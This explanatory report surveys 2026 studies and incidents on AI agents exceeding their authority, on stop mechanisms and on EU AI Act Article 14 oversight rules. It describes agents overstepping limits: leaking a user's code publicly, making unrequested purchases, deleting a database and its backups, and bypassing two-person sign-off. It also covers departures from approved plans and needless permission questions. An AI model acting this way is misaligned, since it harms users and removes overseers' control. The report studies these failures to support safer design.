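In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, the same researchers found that some people deliberately skipped checks on unimportant work. Others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking, one of them when an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. Participants also described long exchanges in which they kept answering "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this" without thinking about the content, although a log of the session would show them as constantly involved.

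These results are a problem for developers who treat passing tests as a guarantee, as some of those Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did. A test is good evidence about the behaviour it covers, but somebody has to ask what the tests leave out to catch a silent defect.

### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent's authority is what the person has allowed it to do, which may be less than what it is able to do. Three studies from late 2026 examined how agents exceed their authority. The studies used very different evidence, so their numbers are not comparable.

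Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built a controlled test by turning 44 documented cases into tasks and adding 242 variations, for a total of 286. Each task specifies what the user asked for, what counts as finishing, and one or more actions the user did not authorise. In one, a user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent solves the problem, but in the process it posts some of the user's sensitive code in a public reply from her account. The test environment made such actions technically possible, but every task could be finished without them.

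The researchers ran every task once with each combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort).

Even among completed runs, 19.1% included an unauthorised action. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when somebody had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

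Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. That figure applies to tasks like theirs, which they built from cases where an agent had gone wrong, adding pressure to do so again. It may be too high for most everyday tasks, which put less pressure on an agent to overstep. It may also be too low, because the test counted only the unauthorised actions that the researchers had listed beforehand. The tasks were also short, limited to five minutes each.

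Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the software, the reasoning effort and the subject of the task. Asking may not have caused the difference, since an agent that interprets its instructions cautiously may both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user was also ideal, because it was always available, never tired, and refused every unauthorised action the agent proposed. Someone who approves 97% of prompts would have let some of those actions through, and they would have counted as authorised even though nobody had really considered them.

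In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues studied users' complaints about agents. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and used a language model to find descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way the user did not expect. The model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories.

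People complained about 276 cases in which the agent took a consequential action without checking first, and 81 in which it asked for permission or input when it should have carried on. The researchers rightly don't treat these counts as a measure of how often each failure happens. When they surveyed 73 experienced users, the categories that people had most often experienced were not the ones that appeared most often on Reddit. People are probably more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question.

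The survey participants rated unnecessary questions among the least serious failures, at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. That rating makes sense for a single question, but the August experiment suggests that each needless prompt may make people a little less likely to read the next one, an effect they may not associate with unnecessary questions.

Acting without asking belonged to a more worrying group. Across the 23 categories, people expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice. These ratings are partly guesses, because participants had experienced the failure in only 187 of the 365 ratings. Those who had experienced a failure rated it less serious and easier to notice than those who had not. Still, users will always see an unneeded question, but they may not notice an unauthorised action.

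The Reddit posts also show a weakness of plan approval. In 763 cases, the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan it had agreed with the user. Approving a good plan does little unless something checks the work against it. Ordinary software could do some of this checking, for example by pausing the agent when it touches a file or an account that the approved plan doesn't mention.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) selected 695 incidents from two public databases of AI incidents. In each, the failure arose between a deployed system and the people using or encountering it. They sorted the incidents into 12 types, and an incident could belong to several. The most common type, with 261 incidents, was a system doing more than the user had asked or reaching further than the user understood. For instance, when a journalist asked OpenAI's agent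 Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31.

All 12 types appeared both when people took part in each step and when the system worked mostly by itself. Wang and colleagues conclude that reducing an agent's independence changes the form failures take more than it prevents them. Their counts can't show how many failures it prevents, because the databases record only failures that became public, not sessions without failures. The conclusion is more convincing as a warning against relying on an approval step alone. The step may be missing for the one operation that matters, or the person may approve without looking. An agent may also have the access rights of someone the system already trusts. In one incident at Amazon, an agent with an engineer's access made a change that normally required two people to sign off, and a cloud service was down for about 13 hours.

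### What a working stop needs

When approval fails, the person may still be able to stop the agent. The *Social Science Research Council*, drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes four things people need for this: enough knowledge of the system, enough visibility into what it is doing, real control over it, and time to step in.

A stop command has to reach the software while it is working. Summer Yue's messages didn't, and she had to run to her computer. In another incident collected by Wang and colleagues, an Amazon Alexa speaker in Germany started playing loud music at 2 a.m. while its owner was out. He couldn't stop it from his phone, so the neighbours called the police, who unplugged it. In both cases, people regained control by a different route from the one they used to give instructions. A dependable stop button should send its signal straight to the program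 that runs the agent, without waiting for a language model to interpret it, and should work from wherever the person is likely to be.

An order to stop also has to arrive in time. One coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Hardly anyone could have read and understood the command and stopped it that quickly. Of the 60 incidents in which people could see the failure but had no real chance to prevent it, 54 involved systems working mostly by themselves. For actions this fast, the protection has to be in place beforehand, as a limit on what the agent may delete or as a delay before deletion becomes final.

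Stopping the agent's main program may not be enough, because the agent may have started other programs, scheduled a job for later or handed part of the work to other agents. All of these have to stop too, and stay stopped until the person restarts them. A program at an Australian telecommunications company kept sending technicians to places where nobody needed them while staff were trying to stop it. Technicians already on the road would have kept driving after the program stopped, so somebody also had to call them back.

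Stopping an agent can also leave its work in a bad state. Suppose the charity's agent moves each address by deleting it from the old mailing service and then adding it to the new one. If the manager stops it between the two steps, the address is lost. If the agent adds the address first, the worst result is a duplicate. A designer can choose the safer order, or let the agent finish the address it is on before it halts. Stopping safely may be more complicated for a robot, since an arm that goes limp when somebody presses the stop button will drop whatever it is holding.

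After stopping an agent, a person needs confirmation that it has stopped and a list of what has changed. Both should come from the program that controls the agent, since the agent's own account may be wrong. The person may also need to undo some of the work. That may be impossible if the agent could delete the backups, so they need to be stored where it has no permission to change them.

A full stop is often more than the situation requires. If the manager notices a problem with one batch, she may want the agent to skip it and carry on with the others. Wang and colleagues found few controls of this kind between letting a system run and switching it off. If stopping the agent means losing an hour of work, people may waste time waiting until they are certain they should stop it. A pause button that keeps the work so far would reduce what they lose by stopping it unnecessarily.

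### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these needs legal requirements. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems (*European Commission's Article 14* page, version of 27 July 2026). According to the *National Law Review*, these include stand-alone systems for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 14 would probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but normally not one that tidies its owner's inbox.

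Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build them into the system or specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for problems, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use it, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

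The article doesn't require anyone to approve every action. Its closest requirement is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force a few days earlier postponed them. *artificialintelligenceact.eu's Article 113* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the stand-alone systems. The date for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association *Leaseurope*.

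Article 14 also says that overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The experiments support this criticism. The people who missed silent defects were confident at the time, and a warning about automation bias might not have helped them work out which code to doubt. For testers who had already answered 50 prompts, reducing the number of prompts would probably have helped more than a reminder to concentrate.

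The article sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. A provider could measure how well overseers catch errors as Anthropic did, by mixing a harmless imitation of a dangerous action in with real actions and counting how many people refuse it. The result would be more informative if the overseers were tested while doing their own jobs with their usual workload.
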